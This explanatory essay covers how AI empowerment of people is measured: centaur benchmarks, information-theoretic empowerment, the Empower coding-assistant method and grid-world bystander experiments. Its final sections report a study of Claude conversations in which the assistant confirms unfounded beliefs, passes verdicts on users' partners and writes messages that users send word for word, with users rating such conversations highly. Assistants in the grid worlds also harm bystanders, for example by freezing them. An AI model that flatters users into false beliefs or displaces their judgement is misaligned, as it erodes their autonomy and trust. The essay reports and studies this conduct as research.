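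Publishing the AI's solo score, as their design requires, at least makes this visible. According to *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, researchers have not yet identified the tasks where human judgement adds value beyond the most advanced models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did better than the people it was compared with on the paper's 1,886 test items, which covered subjects such as factual knowledge and detecting deception.

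An employer who wants to cut staff can use the same comparison between the human-AI pair and the AI alone. For System A, an extra minute of human time adds almost nothing, so removing one would lose almost nothing. *Cyborg evals*, a blog post, proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. It also suggests tracking how much of the pair's score the model can reach alone, to forecast full automation. Centaur evaluations therefore measure whether people and AI complement each other, but those who use them don't have to preserve that complementarity.

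### What the early benchmarks have found

The most complete test so far covers programming. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 computer science students and recent graduates four tasks each, two to do alone and two with GitHub's Copilot assistant, with an hour per task. They fully solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with Copilot. The model used in Copilot solved 3 of 450 without a person.

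The AI scored low because Luo and colleagues selected tasks that models usually fail. They kept a type of task only if their baseline model solved no more than 5% of the examples they tried and other leading models no more than 10%. To make the tasks hard for models, they used vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. They also added tedious parts that would slow down anyone working by hand. The experiment therefore can't show how often ordinary programming needs both a person and an AI. But the selection didn't guarantee the rise from 17 to 28, which is good evidence that people could use a model that was nearly useless alone.

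That evidence will quickly become outdated because it comes from models available in July 2025. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and they hope to track how this changes. A benchmark that requires collaboration has to keep discarding tasks as agents learn to do them without help, and the remaining tasks may become less and less like real jobs.

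*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati et al., 2026) tested whether the model that does a task best is also the best helper. On seven tasks taken from real work, each model either did the job itself or wrote guidance for a weaker model that then did it. A panel of language models compared the results without knowing which was which. On five of the seven tasks, the best performer was not the best helper. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any model, and only one model's guidance helped on average.

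This supports the complaint that a model's score when working alone is a poor guide to how well it helps. However, the "worker" was a machine, and a person can ignore bad guidance, resent it, or remember it for next time.

People who agree that augmentation matters may still disagree about what counts as augmentation. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), two people ranked benchmark questions by their relevance to automating work and then by their relevance to augmenting it. Their agreement was 0.72 for automation and 0.59 for augmentation, on a scale where 1 means that the rankings match at the top. Two raters are too few to settle much, but the lower agreement on augmentation is consistent with the many meanings that people give to "empowering".

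### Counting options in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, offers a measure that needs no task and no score. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined what is here called formal empowerment, which measures how much an actor's choices can influence its future situation:

formal empowerment = maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(next *n* actions; situation after *n* steps)

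The I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose someone presses a button in a lift that serves four floors, each equally likely to be chosen. If the lift obeys its buttons, an observer who learns which one was pressed can narrow four possible destinations to one, a gain of two bits. If the lift ignores its buttons and stops at random, knowing which one was pressed doesn't help predict the destination, so the mutual information is zero. The passenger could still end up at any of the four floors, but has no influence over which one comes next.

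The formula takes a maximum because people do not use all the influence they have. An elevator passenger who goes to the third floor every day could have gone to other floors, and formal empowerment counts those too.

In a fully predictable world, where each plan leads to one definite place, the formula reduces to

formal empowerment = log₂(number of places the person can reach in *n* steps)

Someone who can reach 4 rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If an assistant unlocks a door and the person can now reach 16, they have 4 bits. Those 12 extra rooms would add less than 0.02 bits for someone who could already reach 1,000, so the measure gives the most weight to helping people who have few options.

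### Training an assistant to widen someone's options

Most assistants try to infer what their user wants and then help with that. The cooking assistant CLIPS, for example, inferred from the kneading of dough that its user wanted to make pizza. An assistant that infers the wrong goal will give the wrong help. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's control over their surroundings, whatever their goal. After the assistant acts, a program estimates how this control, called empowerment, has changed, and training makes the actions that increased it more likely.

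Calculating empowerment exactly is rarely practical. A person with four possible moves at each step has more than a million possible sequences of ten moves. As a shortcut, Du and colleagues had a program simulate random actions from the person's position and measure how widely the end points spread. They tested the idea in small grid worlds and with real people steering a simulated spacecraft.

In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues proposed measuring effective empowerment, the influence a person's actions have given how that person actually behaves, instead of the maximum influence they could have. They trained a neural network to distinguish situations that followed a particular action from situations that did not. If the network can do this easily, the action made a difference. The method worked in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, though a simulated cook played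 the human's role.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They had noticed that coding assistants often begin well but then guess at something the programmer has not decided, leaving the programmer to find and fix the wrong part. They wanted an assistant that writes the obvious code and stops when the programmer has a real choice to make.

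Their method, called Empower, needs only finished programs. It picks a random point in a program and asks a language model how likely each following token is, given only the code so far. It then finds the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂(probability of the whole continuation) < η

where η is a threshold that the researchers set. Finally, it trains the assistant to write that continuation and nothing more.

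Suppose the code so far ends in "for i", and the program continues with "in", "range", an opening bracket and then "n". The language model might give these four tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.5. With η at 0.32, the probability of the whole continuation must stay above about 0.80. That probability is 0.90 after three tokens and 0.45 after four, so the assistant learns to stop after the bracket and let the programmer say how many times the loop should run.

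Predictable text carries little information about where a program is going, so a programmer gains little influence by writing it. An assistant that writes this text empowers the programmer by bringing them sooner to a choice that matters.

However, the method measures how unpredictable the next words are, which only sets an upper limit on their influence. A variable's name is hard to predict and rarely matters, yet the assistant may stop and wait for the programmer to type it. Failing to stop for a choice that matters is a more serious mistake. When nearly all programmers make the same choice, the assistant will make it for everyone, including a programmer who had a good reason to choose differently.

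### What happened when people used it

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model playing the programmer. With Empower, the simulated programmer solved on average nearly three times as many problems as it did with assistants trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. A model also wrote the training programs, so human writing influenced this stage only through what the models had learned earlier.

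They also scored each correct program by how much the programmer had to read and write:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

An incorrect program scores zero. Under this formula, a correct 400-token program scores about 0.82 if the programmer writes it all, and about 0.96 if the assistant writes it all and the programmer only reads it. The measure of success is therefore highest when the assistant makes every decision correctly, even though the method is meant to leave decisions to people. Joint scores in centaur evaluations have the same weakness.

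The study with real people is more informative. Eighteen programmers each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. One assistant had been trained with Empower, using a much looser threshold than in the simulation. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens at a time.

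| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. Most people preferred the assistant that wrote less for them, which supports Shneiderman's belief that users want control. But the main results are about preferences and edits, and a programmer can like an assistant without solving more problems. Neither assistant was very good, since participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from each.

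Ellis and colleagues tested their approach only on competition problems and with a small model that completes lines of code. They expect it to suit agents too. An agent would take an action when the person would predictably have taken it. But a programmer who hands an agent a whole task is asking it to make many unpredictable choices, so it is less clear where the agent should stop.

### Options that the person does not want

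Formal empowerment counts options regardless of their value. A person who can enter any of sixteen identical broom cupboards has 4 bits of empowerment, while a person choosing between two cancer treatments has 1.

This matters most for someone who already knows what they want. A tired man, for example, may want only to get to his bedroom, along a corridor full of boxes. An assistant can clear the boxes, which would save him a minute, or unlock a distant door to 12 rooms he will never enter. If he could reach the bedroom within the time considered even with the boxes in place, clearing them adds no bits of empowerment, while unlocking the door adds 2. Effective empowerment does not solve this, because if he always goes straight to bed, his actions are perfectly predictable and his effective empowerment is zero, however much the assistant helps.

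Preserving a person's options can get in the way of their goal. A spacecraft that has landed can go to fewer places than one that is hovering, so an assistant rewarded only for preserving options would have an incentive to keep its pilot from landing. Developers can avoid this by also rewarding the assistant for the task, but then they need to know what the task is, which training for empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Empowerment is most useful as a goal when the assistant has little idea what the person wants, or when the person has not decided.

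### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that widens its user's options may narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that colleagues struggle to find one. The assistant harms them unintentionally, because its learned objective doesn't include their convenience.

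To test whether helping one person can disempower another, Yang and colleagues built five-by-five grid worlds, each containing a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk towards goals that keep moving to new squares, and an assistant learns to help only the user. Yang and colleagues then measure how much the bystander's actions influence the state of the world three steps later. If the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random, they count the bystander as disempowered.

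The assistants were trained either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
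| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by acting, and others by failing to act. One that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal itself. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no reason to go there.

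Goal inference did far worse once the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. This result is only weak evidence for preferring empowerment as a training goal, because neither method considered the bystander's interests, and the resulting harm depended on training details unrelated to how much anyone values bystanders.

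The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. When Yang and colleagues added the user's and the bystander's empowerment together with equal weight, the bystander gained influence in 52% of the layouts where it had lost some, and its influence did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Somebody has to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up, and nobody can work out from the mathematics whether a manager's time should count for more than a colleague's. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is much harder in an office than in a grid of 25 squares.

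### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Grid-world experiments cannot show whether an AI distorts people's opinions. *Who's in Charge?*, published by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in January 2026, looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. An automated system built on language models rated how much each conversation risked disempowering the user, so that researchers did not have to read private messages.

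| Kind of risk | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's unfounded belief that others are persecuting them | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner toxic, and the user adopts the verdict | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes an emotional message that the user sends word for word | About 1 in 6,000 |

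Milder cases were much more common, occurring in about one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or how to live. Severe risk of distorted beliefs was rare, but a service with ten million conversations a day would still have about 7,700 such conversations daily.

Sharma and colleagues measured risk and could seldom see what users did afterwards. A person who sends a message that Claude wrote may have meant every word, and even close friends might disagree about whether a value judgement is someone's own. The ratings depend on how a language model classifies such cases. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing subjects or periods than for counting people harmed. The risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study could not establish why.

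Users tended to give the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's judgement, some with regret, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to disempower people in ways they enjoy, much as ratings of a single chat favour a warm manner that does users no lasting good.

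### Which kinds of power each measure captures

A person can gain ability, control, skill or bargaining power from a system, and no existing measure covers all four.

| Measure | Ability | Control | Skill | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur evaluation | Yes, on the chosen task | Only if researchers also record who decided what | Only with a later test without AI | Partly, by comparison with the AI alone |
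| Formal empowerment | Counts possible outcomes, not their worth | Yes, as influence over outcomes | No | No |
| Disempowerment in conversations | No | Yes, over beliefs, values and actions | Indirectly, through signs of dependence | No |

"Control" means something different in the last two rows. A chatbot that persuades a user to believe a conspiracy theory takes away none of the user's options, so the user's formal empowerment may not change. The conversation study would detect this case but would miss an agent that took away an option without discussing it. Questionnaires about a sense of control, which Kulveit and colleagues include among their proposed measures, could miss both cases.

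Researchers have to test people without the assistant to measure their skill. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people new problems to solve without help, before and after they work with the AI. Training methods based on empowerment don't include such a test. They always calculate the person's influence with the assistant present, so an assistant that opens doors for someone would earn full reward even if that person was forgetting how to open them.

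A person's bargaining power depends on what others would lose if that person left. Centaur evaluations can estimate part of this loss, although their designers present the figure as a measure of collaboration. If the worker left, the employer would lose one point of performance with System A and 40 points with System B, even though the worker scores nearly the same with either system and gets nearly the same help from each. A worker whom thousands of others could replace tomorrow would still have little leverage with System B, because the employer would be without those 40 points for only a day.
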